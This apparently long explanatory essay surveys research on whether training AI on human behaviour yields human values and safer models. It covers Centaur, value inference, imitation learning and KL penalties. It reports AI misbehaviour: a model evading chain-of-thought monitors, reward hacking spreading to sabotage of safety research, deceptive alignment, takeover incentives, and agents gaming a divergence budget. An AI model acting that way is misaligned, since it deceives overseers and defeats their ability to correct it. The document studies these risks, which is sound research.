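Hiding the trace doesn't remove all the pressure on it. The same network writes the trace and the answer, so training it to write answers that look good may also change the traces. If human raters can see the traces, their opinions of the traces may affect the reward model too. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) names another cause in its title, a reward that doesn't match what the developer wants.

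OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation, which calls the decrease "substantial". OpenAI says that preserving monitorability is still a core goal, but that developers also need ways to check a model's alignment without relying on its chain of thought. The overview doesn't give a cause, so the decrease doesn't settle whether developers should reward readable traces.

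OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. These results are encouraging, but less informative traces would also have lowered the count if the flags depended partly on what the models wrote in them.

A change in design could matter more than any of these rewards. According to Fortune (2026), Astra is a looped Transformer, which runs information through the same layers several times before it writes a token. Several safety experts told Fortune they were worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies taking the technique further. One of them, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. If the 60-layer model ran through its layers four times for each token,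 it would need to write only two tokens along the way, instead of nine, to get through the same 600 layers' worth of steps. Training on human reasoning might make what the model wrote clear, but it wouldn't reveal the steps in between.

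## Does learning how people think give a model human values?

Developers would have less need for readable reasoning if they could trust what a model was trying to do. Training a model on human thought may not justify that trust, though some people hope it will make the model care about what people care about. A model can learn to predict people's choices, and even to group things as people do, without acting on what people value. A successful con artist, for example, predicts his victims very well and shares nearly all their concepts.

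### Predicting what people choose

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a language model that predicts what people will do in psychology experiments. The researchers rewrote 160 experiments as text and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on the records, which cover 10,681,650 choices made by 60,092 people. In one experiment, participants learn which trees grow best in two gardens. The text gives the instructions and then, for each tree, how leafy and branchy it was, which key the participant pressed and how many points they got.

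The fine-tuning loss counted only the tokens that recorded people's choices. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a tenth of the participants, whom they had kept out of training, and on experiments it had never seen. The table gives the average loss per choice, so lower is better. A loss of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice the person made, and 0.58 corresponds to about 56%.

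| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling game with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. Some of the new experiments were closer to the training data than others. For example, the training data had no gambling games with exactly three options, but it had plenty with two and some with more than three.

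Predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like them, because their earlier choices reveal so much about the next one. Suppose a player has two slot machines. She picks machine 1 for 53 rounds, notices that it has stopped paying, and picks machine 2 for the remaining 47. A program that always predicts she will repeat her last choice is right 98 times out of 99. But if the program plays the game itself, it never switches machines, even if its machine stops paying.

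In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) had Centaur play a game like this, in which the better machine changed after 50 rounds. In some runs, Centaur kept choosing the old machine until the end. Llama without the psychology training predicted choices less well but switched more convincingly. In another game, people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn, but Centaur didn't. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur scored about as well as people in the same game and explored about as much. Both findings could be true, since a player can explore as much as people do on average without adjusting to the number of rounds.

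Other critics took information away from Centaur to see what it relied on. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from four experiments, or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur got worse, but on all four it still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did. With only the string of past choices left, it still beat those models on two. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* also reports that Centaur did worse than the specialised models on some tasks when it wasn't given the past choices.

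Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions. The test with the false instruction is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The people in the record had never seen that instruction and kept pressing other keys, so a good predictor should have ignored it. The test that gave Centaur only past choices is stronger evidence, and it suggests that Centaur often follows the pattern of someone's choices without regard to what the choices are about.

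The cognitive scientist Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were quite unlike a person's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that predicting behaviour doesn't explain it, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes that matching behaviour implies matching mechanisms. Centaur may still be useful to psychologists. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents ran fifty experiments, each with 25 participants simulated by Centaur, and developed theories that could also be applied to ten experiments with real people.

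The main obstacle to getting values out of Centaur is its training objective, not any of these faults. Training rewards it for matching people's mistakes as well as their good choices, as it did the network that learned to predict human Go moves. A more accurate Centaur would predict more of people's mistakes, but its training still wouldn't teach it to help anyone avoid them.

### Sharing people's concepts

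A model represents each thing it knows about as a list of numbers, and it treats things with similar numbers as alike. These similarities may differ from the ones people see. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, trained vision models on people's judgements of similarity. People compare things at several levels of abstraction at once. A dachshund is a lot like a poodle, somewhat like a cat, and more like a trout than like a lorry, because dachshunds and trout are both animals.

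Judging similarity the way people do might help a model learn values, because it affects what the model concludes from a penalty. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, imagine a household robot that is penalized for stealing sweets. Its owner would like it to conclude that it shouldn't steal anything else either, without having to try stealing other things first.

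In the simplest case that they work out, a model has tried two actions, with moral scores $y_0$ and $y_1$, and has to guess the score of a new one:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{c\,(y_0 + y_1)}{1 + d}$$

Here $c$ is how similar the new action is to each of the old ones (assumed to be the same for both), and $d$ is how similar the old ones are to each other. Suppose the robot has stolen sweets and kept a lost wallet, and each action scored −2 on a scale from −3 to 3. Now it considers taking a bicycle. If it rates the similarities as a person might, with $c = 0.8$ and $d = 0.6$, it expects a score of −2. If it treats bicycles as having little to do with sweets or wallets and sets $c$ to 0.1, it expects −0.25, and it may well take the bicycle to learn the actual score.

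Wynn and colleagues tested the idea with a program that chose among short descriptions of actions. In each of 1,000 rounds, it saw ten of the 50 actions, picked one, and received a score based on people's moral judgements. The program used a fixed table of how similar the actions were, which the researchers took from various language models. When the table was closer to people's own judgements of similarity, the program learned faster, chose fewer bad actions and judged new actions better. The results held for ten kinds of judgement, including honesty and fairness.

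The comparison is fairly clean because the program got only the similarity table from each language model. But the program's world was very small, and each action had a single score whatever the circumstances, so taking a bicycle to fetch a doctor would have needed its own entry.

Wynn and colleagues describe human-like representations as helpful but not sufficient, and the formula shows why. If the owner is a thief and gives the robot +2 for the sweets and +2 for the wallet, the robot with human-like concepts expects +2 for the bicycle. The values it learns depend on the scores somebody gives it, so it learns a thief's values just as quickly as an honest person's.

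### Why choices don't reveal values

A model might be able to work out the scores by watching what people do. The standard method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward that would explain people's behaviour. It usually assumes that people choose what is best for them, apart from random mistakes. But people also repeat the same mistakes, and the method treats those repeated mistakes as preferences.

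Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They divide a person into a reward function $R$, which gives a value to every action in every situation, and a planner $p$, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's good sense and all of their biases. If $\pi$ is everything the person would do in every possible situation, then

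$$p(R) = \pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that an AI already knows a person's policy $\pi$ (how they act in every situation) perfectly, as an ideal Centaur would. The AI needs the person's reward function $R$, but it has only one equation, $p(R) = \pi$, and both $R$ and the planner $p$, which turns rewards into actions, are unknown.

Take a woman called Ana, who smokes a cigarette after dinner every night and always fastens her seat belt. Let the values of not smoking and not fastening the belt be 0. Each row of the table explains everything she does:

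| How Ana chooses | Value of smoking | Value of the seat belt | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She always picks what she values most | +1 | +1 | Buy her cigarettes and check her seat belt |
| She always picks what she values least | −1 | −1 | Take away the cigarettes and the seat belt |
| She follows fixed habits and values nothing | 0 | 0 | Nothing would |
| She picks what she values, except when a craving wins | −1 | +1 | Help her give up smoking and leave the seat belt alone |

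The Ana who always gets it wrong is the rational Ana with two minus signs added. If $-p$ is a planner that treats every value as its opposite, then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

so she behaves identically. Watching Ana for longer won't help, because all four explanations agree about every dinner and every car journey to come. The AI can't play safe either. Whatever it does on her behalf, some set of values that fits her behaviour makes its actions at least half as bad as the worst it could have done.

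When several explanations fit the same evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an explanation, and found that this preference favours the wrong explanations. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce Ana's behaviour. The habit explanation needs hardly anything more, and the rational one needs only a rule that gives a value of 1 to whatever she does. But the explanation with the craving also has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is.

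In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods such as chocolate and wine. A full account of someone's values would have to separate this effect from what the person really thought the goods were worth, and explain why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the silly explanations are among the simplest, given a reasonable programming language, and that a sensible explanation is about as simple as its exact opposite. They also argue, but don't prove, that sensible explanations are more complicated than silly ones, citing the number of known biases and the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple theory of human rationality.

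### What people assume about each other

Nobody who met Ana would think she hated seat belts. People constantly judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and they often agree. The same proof applies to a person watching Ana as to an AI, so Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as evidence of shared assumptions about human psychology, which they call normative assumptions. If a developer could write down enough of these assumptions, an AI might learn the rest from behaviour.

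A few such assumptions would rule out many explanations of Ana's behaviour. If people mostly try to get what they want, Ana doesn't choose what she values least. If everybody wants something, she doesn't act from habit alone. But these assumptions don't settle whether she smokes because she enjoys it or because she can't stop. Anyone who wants to help her needs to know which it is, and people's assumptions differ on this question. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people's opinions about their own values changed with the order of the questions.

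*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) also objects to representing a person's values as a reward function, because putting them all on a single scale loses the relations between them. Ana may want to give up smoking so that she can keep up with her grandchildren, and want that because she loves them. A value of −1 for smoking records none of this, so an AI given only that number couldn't tell that a treatment that kept her in hospital all summer would defeat her purpose in quitting.

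Reports of reasoning can separate motives that lead to the same choice. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is one of the 990 hands he could have. But he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to whoever has the better cards. She may want the money and expect to win because she has worked out the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens, and be letting him win to flatter him. These explanations attribute opposite values to Alice, though her choice is the same in both. Anyone who could see whether she was thinking about the odds or about flattering Bob would know which explanation was right.

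Armstrong and Mindermann's Alice is a short computer program, so an observer can see which estimate leads to the decision. The observer still has to trust that a variable named after Bob's behaviour really represents it. If Alice were human, the observer would have only her own account of her reasoning, and she wouldn't admit in front of Bob that she hoped to flatter him.

What people say is also part of their behaviour, so the proof covers it too. If Ana lights a cigarette and says "I really should stop", she may want to stop, but she would say the same if she wanted to go on smoking and said the opposite of what she wanted. Her words are evidence of what she wants only if people usually try to say what they want. This is another normative assumption, and an AI can't learn it from transcripts. But it's a modest assumption that hardly anyone would dispute, and it lets an AI learn far more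 about what Ana wants than it could from her choices alone.

People's explanations of their choices will sometimes be false. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were wrong about why they had picked a pair of stockings, though they were presumably right that they wanted good ones. People may know their aims better than the causes of their choices, and the aims are what matter for learning values.

### Which human traits come along?

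A model that learns from people also learns things it should not. Wynn and colleagues cite several studies that traced racial and gender biases in language models to the text used to train them. They also warn that training on human feedback can hide such biases without removing them.

Training on human behaviour may also give a model human habits of reasoning. Binz and colleagues left all experiments on logic out of Centaur's training, yet the training made it better at predicting people's answers to logic questions modelled on a law-school admission test. It also moved Centaur closer to people on a set of ten measures of behaviour. Learning how people gamble and remember seems to have taught the model something about how they reason. However, if Llama gave too high a probability to people answering the logic questions correctly, Centaur could have improved just by lowering that probability,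 without learning any particular human error.

The subject of the text can affect a model's conduct as well as its opinions. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) describes an experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model factual text about reward hacks, which are ways of getting a high score without doing the task. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where such hacks worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting to sabotage safety research. The text was not the only cause, because the training also rewarded cheating, but it showed the model that cheating was possible and how to do it.

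Other researchers had already seen bad conduct spread from one task to others. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Marks and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation, the Persona Selection Model. In pretraining, a language model learns to imitate all the kinds of people and characters in its training text. Later training selects one of them, the assistant, and adjusts its character. Besides teaching a bad programming habit, training a model to write insecure code might therefore make the assistant more like the sort of person who would write such code.

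A finding by Wichers and colleagues (2025) fits this account. When they told a model to misbehave during training, it was less likely to misbehave afterwards without the instruction. Similarly, a student who cheats because the teacher asked for a demonstration isn't necessarily dishonest. But the model might also have learned a much simpler lesson, to misbehave only when asked.

If the persona account is right, a model trained on human text learns to imitate many people with different values, including con artists and nurses, more than it acquires human values of its own. Developers then have to decide which of these people the model should resemble and how to make it resemble them.

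Human reasons may be useful at this stage because a reason can apply to more situations than a single example. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained models on documents that explained why an AI should behave in certain ways. This improved the models' behaviour in new situations more than examples of good behaviour alone did, and some of the benefit remained after later reinforcement learning.

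### Rewarding good behaviour directly

Jagadeesh and colleagues chose fifteen traits that they thought an AI should have, such as truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and care about risks, and rewarded a model for showing them. They did not ask the model to work out what people value from what people do or write.

A language model wrote the training conversations. Each conversation had its own rubric and tested one trait in one of twelve fields, such as health, law or engineering. In one test, a user said they were coming off a benzodiazepine (a type of sedative) that week, didn't need a doctor and wanted some calm films to watch. A model with ordinary training recommended five films. The model with the new training warned that stopping suddenly can cause seizures, advised the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist how to stop safely, and then recommended some films. An AI that learned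 values only from requests would have no reason to mention the seizures.

The conversations made up just 5% of the reinforcement learning data. The baseline model had the same amount of training without them.

| What the 5% contained | Tests | Result compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve fields | 53 tests of safety, honesty and health advice | Better on 44, by an average of 9.1 points over all 53 |
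| Health only | 19 tests unrelated to health | Better on 17, by an average of 11.3 points over all 19 |
| All twelve fields, but rewarded for general helpfulness | 10 representative tests | No significant improvement |

The model trained only on health conversations cheated less on programming problems that had no honest solution. Its score for avoiding such cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. It's hard to see how it could have learned this from medical facts, so the training seems to have changed something more general, as the persona account would predict. The last row of the table shows that the conversations did little by themselves, and that the benefit came from what the developers chose to reward.

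The training also made the model refuse more often. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% of answers on the safety tests, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. Refusing can make a model look safer, but the extra refusals don't account for the whole improvement. When Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only the questions that both models had answered, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

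In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, OpenAI wrote down its normative assumptions and trained on them. This avoids the problem of inferring values from behaviour, but only because a few people at one company decided what the values should be. Jagadeesh and colleagues don't claim their fifteen traits are the right ones, and say the choice should involve democratic debate.

The table of explanations for Ana's behaviour also applies to the model. The model might tell the truth because it values honesty, out of habit, or because it has noticed that it's being tested and wants to pass. The health-only result counts against a narrow habit. To check whether the model was behaving differently because it recognised the tests, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked at 16 tests built with material from real conversations with users, which would be harder for a model to recognise as tests. The new model did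 better on 14 of them, but by an average of only 3.6 points.

They also tried to corrupt the new model. An instruction to play a bad doctor lowered the baseline's average score on five health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, and the new model's from 0.455 to 0.336. In another experiment, they fine-tuned models to give dangerous medical advice. A model that had not been through the reinforcement learning stage then scored 0.46 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, on unrelated questions about its values, while the new model scored 0.07 lower. The 5% may not explain this difference, because the new model had also been through a whole extra stage of training, and any long stage of reinforcement learning might have made its behaviour harder to change.

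## Is a model that imitates people safer than one that does not?

Nobody can yet confirm what a model values, but a developer might not need to know if the model only ever did what people do. People cause a great deal of harm, but they have never wiped out humanity, so some researchers think imitating people is one of the safer things an advanced AI system could do. Others would keep knowledge of people out of AI systems as far as possible, because a system without it would struggle to deceive or manipulate anyone.

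### The argument from poor imitation

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that a very advanced system trained only to predict what a person would do would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be easy to tell apart from a person, whereas training pushes the system towards being indistinguishable from people. Cohen and Hutter think that anyone who predicts this outcome needs a very careful argument.

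Cohen and Hutter's claim is about extinction, not harm in general. A perfect imitation of a con artist would still cheat people, and a model that picks up racial bias from its training text is imitating that text accurately. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitation learners with reinforcement learning agents that plan far ahead, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like. They want regulators to restrict the spread of those agents without putting the same burden on imitation learners.

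They reply to six counter-arguments, most of which suggest that something inside the imitator could take over its behaviour for purposes of its own. Two of these concern what a model might learn when it copies human reasoning.

### Could a copy of a planner have its own goals?

Krueger (2019) argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that a flexible model that learns to imitate people's decisions will probably learn something like the planning behind them, but not exactly the same thing. The difference could be dangerous. For example, a person might plan only a limited time ahead, while the model learns to plan in a similar way without that limit.

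Suppose a shop manager orders stock by planning twelve weeks ahead. If nothing she sells keeps for longer than that, a planner with no time limit would place the same orders. A model trained on her orders could therefore learn either way of planning. If it learned to plan without a time limit and then ran the shop, it would have a reason to start influencing who will own the street in fifty years.

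Cohen and Hutter answer a slightly different version of the argument, in which a model biased toward simple explanations learns to "achieve this goal in the best possible way" instead of "achieve this goal as a person would", because the first idea is simpler. They reply that the best possible way to achieve almost any goal includes taking over the world to make success more certain, and that no person has ever acted like that. Even people who try very hard, such as engineers who make ever smaller computer chips, are easy to tell apart from such a planner, and a model clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell them apart too.

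A model also has to explain all its training data, not just the shop orders. An explanation in which people plan perfectly in a few situations but behave normally in most others would be odd. If a small change to the model would explain the data better, Cohen and Hutter expect an advanced learning algorithm to make it.

This is a good reply for a model trained on a large share of everything people have written. That text includes many managers who go home at six, retire, or decide that a bigger shop isn't worth the trouble, and an unlimited planner would predict all of them badly. The reply is weaker for a model trained only on the orders. Training corrects a mistake only if the mistake makes some prediction worse, and nothing in the orders distinguishes the two planners.

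Krueger was unsure how much the problem matters and listed reasons it might not. One is that mistakes in imitation may be fairly harmless. Centaur's failure to switch slot machines supports this, since it shows too little planning rather than too much. However, a far more capable imitator might fail differently.

### Could an imitator be pretending?

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues described a danger they called deceptive alignment. A model might develop a goal of its own and realise that it is in training. If it acted on the goal during training, its parameters would be changed, so it would behave well until its developers deployed it. They claimed only that this might happen, and their examples all concern a type of reinforcement learning, according to Cohen and Hutter. But many people believe the argument applies to any kind of training, so Cohen and Hutter restate it for imitation.

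Two networks could then give identical answers throughout training. One computes what a person would do and does it. The other computes the same thing, but also contains a planner that chooses whether to act on the result, and during training it always chooses to.

Cohen and Hutter first object that the planner would have no reason to form the beliefs it needs: that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its outputs affect its parameters, and that it will later get a chance to act. Training would have produced a planner only because it helped predict the next human action, and none of these beliefs help with that. The planner could predict just as well if it assumed that nothing existed after the current calculation.

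This objection looks weaker for language models than for imitators in general. The text they learn from includes many descriptions of how developers train, test and release language models, so predicting it requires some knowledge of these processes. A model could know these facts without applying them to itself, but it wouldn't need to learn much more to do so. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, from the AI safety organisation LawZero, cites evidence that AI systems can now detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. Leading systems have also been through reinforcement learning, so this evidence doesn't show that imitation alone would produce the same ability.

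Their other objection is that training would gradually remove the planner. During training, the planner's only useful act is to approve the human-like answer, and Cohen and Hutter write that "a rock could do that." Its parameters would be more useful if they helped with the imitation, so training should gradually repurpose them. They compare this to a network that has learned to recognise objects in pictures and performers in recordings. If its developers stop training it on recordings, it will slowly lose the ability to recognise performers as its parameters specialise in pictures.

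The planner can't easily prevent this, because its only safe choice is to approve the answer, and one choice isn't enough to control how thousands of parameters change. It might survive in a part of the network that had no effect on the answers, since training makes no corrections there. But networks tend to use the same parameters for many purposes, so such a part is less likely to exist. Cohen and Hutter admit that this argument isn't conclusive. It depends on the network's design, and they say that designs that reuse the same parameters at several stages complicate it. Looped Transformers, which GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses, are one such design.

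Neither reply rules out a deceptive imitator, but together they make it seem unlikely that training on imitation alone would produce one and then preserve it, which is roughly what "probably" means in the paper's title.

### What would people do with sudden power?

A more basic objection is that people have never been able to take over the world, so the fact that no human has ever controlled all of humanity does not show whether people would hold back if they could. An AI system with abilities no person has would be in a situation that its training data does not cover, and even a faithful imitation of a person might behave very badly there.

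One reply is that most people who become rich don't gamble the money on becoming a thousand times richer, and a good imitation of them would also be content with what it had. People also tend to gain power slowly, while others watch and push back. And someone who wanted to rule the world would usually still want other people in it, including their friends and family.

The last point helps with extinction but not with tyranny. Suppose 1% of people would take absolute power if someone offered it to them. A perfect imitation of a randomly chosen person would then take it 1% of the time. If a developer made the same offer to imitations of 1,000 randomly chosen people, the chance that at least one would accept is $1 - 0.99^{1000}$, or more than 99.99%. The real percentage could be much higher or lower than 1%, and nobody knows how to measure it.

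*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* also warns that systems with human-like drives and superhuman capabilities could be dangerous. The argument from poor imitation is therefore stronger if an imitator has roughly human abilities.

### An imitator that asks when unsure

An imitator would also be safer if it detected situations where it couldn't predict what the person would do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes one that queries the person in such cases.

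Their imitator starts with a list of possible models of the person, each weighted by how plausible it is. Whenever the person makes a choice, the models that gave that choice a higher probability gain weight relative to the others. The imitator uses a model only if the model's weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all the more plausible ones. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. With the remaining probability, it lets the person choose.

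| | Action A | Action B | Ask the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Second model | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Third model | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| Cautious imitator | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

This imitator does A 20% of the time and B 30% of the time, and asks the other half of the time because the models' probabilities differ so much. If the models all gave the same probabilities, the lowest probabilities for the actions would add up to 1 and the imitator would never ask. An ordinary imitator would average the models' probabilities and act without asking.

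Suppose the models' weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and $\alpha$ is 0.05. The imitator queries the person, who picks A. It then multiplies each weight by the probability that model gave to A, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The new weights are about 0.68, 0.29 and 0.03. The third model is now below the threshold, so the imitator ignores it. The lowest probabilities among the other two are 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, so the imitator now queries the person only 10% of the time.

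That could be a mistake, because someone who fits the third model would still pick A one time in five. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the imitator will always go on taking the true model seriously with a probability of at least

$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{w}$$

where $w$ is the true model's starting weight. If the third model is the true one, $w$ is 0.1, and an $\alpha$ of 0.05 guarantees only a 50% chance. An $\alpha$ of 0.001 guarantees 99%. With that setting, the person would have to pick A four times in a row before the imitator dropped the third model.

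As long as the imitator keeps the true model, it is never more likely than the person to take any particular action without asking. If the person would never do something, the true model gives it a probability of zero, so the lowest probability among the models the imitator keeps is also zero. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove an upper limit on the probability of longer chains of events. Something extremely unlikely with the person in charge the whole time stays unlikely with the imitator in charge, although the limit shrinks much more slowly than the probability under the person.

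An imitator that always asked would meet these guarantees trivially, so the proof must also show that it asks less and less often. If $q_t$ is the probability of asking at decision $t$, the expected value of $\sum_t q_t^3$ is finite. Asking half the time forever would add 0.125 at every decision, and the sum would grow without limit. But the total can still be very large. In the example with three models and an $\alpha$ of 0.001, the theorem allows about 500 billion, so the imitator could ask half the time for four trillion decisions.

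In practice the imitator may learn much faster. The researchers simulated a travel agent who decides what sort of restaurant each of three fussy clients would like, and gave the imitator about half a million possible models of her. Over 20 runs, it consulted her on an average of 487 of roughly 12,300 recommendations, or 4%. No clients quit, though they would have if it had become clear that the recommendations didn't suit them.

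The proof drops earlier theory's requirement that the world reset after a mistake, but it assumes that the true model of the person is on the imitator's list. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that this is unrealistic in many settings, since no computer model matches a person exactly. Someone also has to choose $\alpha$ without knowing the true model's weight, and the person has to remain available for questions.

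If a cautious imitator suddenly gained enormous power, its models would probably give conflicting predictions, and it would ask a person what to do. This helps only if that person is trustworthy, because the theorem guarantees only that the imitator will behave like the person, whether or not the person behaves well.

### How capable can a pure imitator be?

Imitation limits what a system can do. A system that does what people would do won't cure a disease that people can't cure, except by doing the same work faster or in more copies. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero without human examples partly to avoid this limit.

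The cap is slightly above the level of one person, because an imitator of many people can combine a chemist's knowledge with a lawyer's, which few individuals could do, and it doesn't get tired. But it would have trouble with anything that takes people years of learning. A researcher who starts on an unsolved problem knows far more about it after two years than on the first day. An imitator that has finished its training would have to learn those things too, and nobody has yet written down the answers for it to imitate. Some other method would have to update it, and the argument from poor imitation doesn't cover that method.

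If an imitator is safe because this cap leaves it unable to take over the world, it is safe in the same way as any weak system. That may be useful for a while, but a developer who wants a more capable system will add training that rewards results.

### The penalty for straying

Developers of today's reasoning models have added reinforcement learning to their training, so these models are no longer pure imitators. Reinforcement learning does not penalize a model for earning its reward in a very inhuman way unless the developer adds a penalty for poor imitation.

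Many developers have added one. In a simple form, training maximises

$$\text{average reward} - \lambda \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)}$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the new model takes action $a$, $b(a)$ is the probability that the base model does, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in units called nats. A similar penalty kept the Diplomacy agents close to human play.

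The cost of always taking one particular action is $\ln(1/b)$, so it depends on how likely the base model was to take it:

| Probability under the base model | Cost of always taking the action |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.7 nats |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 nats |
| 1 in 22,000 | 10 nats |
| 0 | infinite |

The last row shows why the penalty is attractive for safety. If the base model would never do something, the new model would incur an infinite penalty for learning to do it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows why this protection can fail. The base model only predicts what a trusted person would do. Even if the person would never do something, a careful predictor that hasn't seen enough to rule it out will give it some probability, say 1 in 1,000. The penalty is then only 6.9 nats, when it should be infinite.

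Their theorem shows how a very capable model could exploit this. An ideal predictor considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the shop manager's behaviour, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. One program does what the manager would do, and a slightly longer one does the same until it snows in July, after which it does whatever earns the most reward. If it has never snowed in July, both programs fit everything the predictor has seen.

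If the longer program needs $\Delta$ extra bits, its weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the shorter one. The predictor must therefore assign a probability of at least roughly $2^{-\Delta}$ to a switch in behaviour when the snow comes. A reinforcement learning agent can wait for snow and then make the switch, which adds about $0.69\,\Delta$ nats to its KL divergence from the predictor. If $\Delta$ were 20, that would be 14 nats. A real program would need more than 20 extra bits, but the switch adds to the divergence only once, however long the agent goes on maximising its reward.

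More data on the manager would not solve the problem. Once the predictor's data include snow in July, the agent can wait for snow in August. Cohen and colleagues prove that the simplest event yet to happen becomes more complex only extremely slowly as data accumulate. They compare this to self-driving car companies, which have enormous datasets but still encounter road conditions that none of their cars has seen.

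This matters only if earning the most reward is bad. The researchers argue that it often would be, because real rewards leave out things people care about, and a capable enough agent could earn the most reward by taking control of the reward itself.

### A teacher who says nothing

The theorem is about an ideal predictor that nobody can build, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real one. They used Mixtral, an openly available base model, to write conversations between a teacher and a student. They then trained an agent to write the teacher's lines and rewarded it according to how positive a separate program rated the student's replies. They set a fixed limit of either 10 or 20 nats on how far the agent could depart from Mixtral in a whole conversation, instead of using a penalty.

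The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student tended to be silent too, and the program scored an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5 out of 1. An agent with a limit of 20 nats used much of it on the first few silences. After that, silence was the obvious continuation and used almost none of the limit. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. Agents with a limit of 10 nats couldn't stay silent the whole time, but they used nearly all of it trying.

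When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of conversations, it chose Mixtral's teacher over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time. A budget of 10 nats is enough to make something that happens in 1 in 22,000 conversations happen in all of them. The researchers doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would stay silent after a student wrote "I didn't want to bother you." The agents had probably strayed further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's imitation of it, as the theorem would predict.

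The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can push an imitative model into a simple, inhuman habit with only a small measured departure from that model, but not that a more capable agent would use the same method for something dangerous. The researchers did only seven training runs and discarded one because the agent had not learned to earn much reward. Their fixed budget was also stricter than the usual penalty. When they tried that penalty, it either stopped the agent from learning or lost its effect once the agent had found a good strategy. In R1-Zero's case, the usual penalty was too weak to keep the model close to human text.

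Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the departure from a cautious imitator instead of an ordinary one. When the cautious imitator's list of models includes the true model of the person, its probabilities are never higher than the person's, so the departure from it is never smaller than the departure from the person. If the third model in the earlier table is the true one, always choosing B would depart from the person by 0.2 nats and from the cautious imitator by 1.2. The departure is again infinite for an action that the person would never take.

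The proposal is still theoretical. Nobody knows how to build a good approximation of the cautious imitator at the size of a language model, and the researchers are reluctant to rely on simple substitutes where a mistake could be catastrophic. The agent would sometimes have to stop and ask for help, and the researchers expect its tie to human behaviour to limit its performance. They hope for a system that is moderately better than people and avoids catastrophe, rather than the best possible system.

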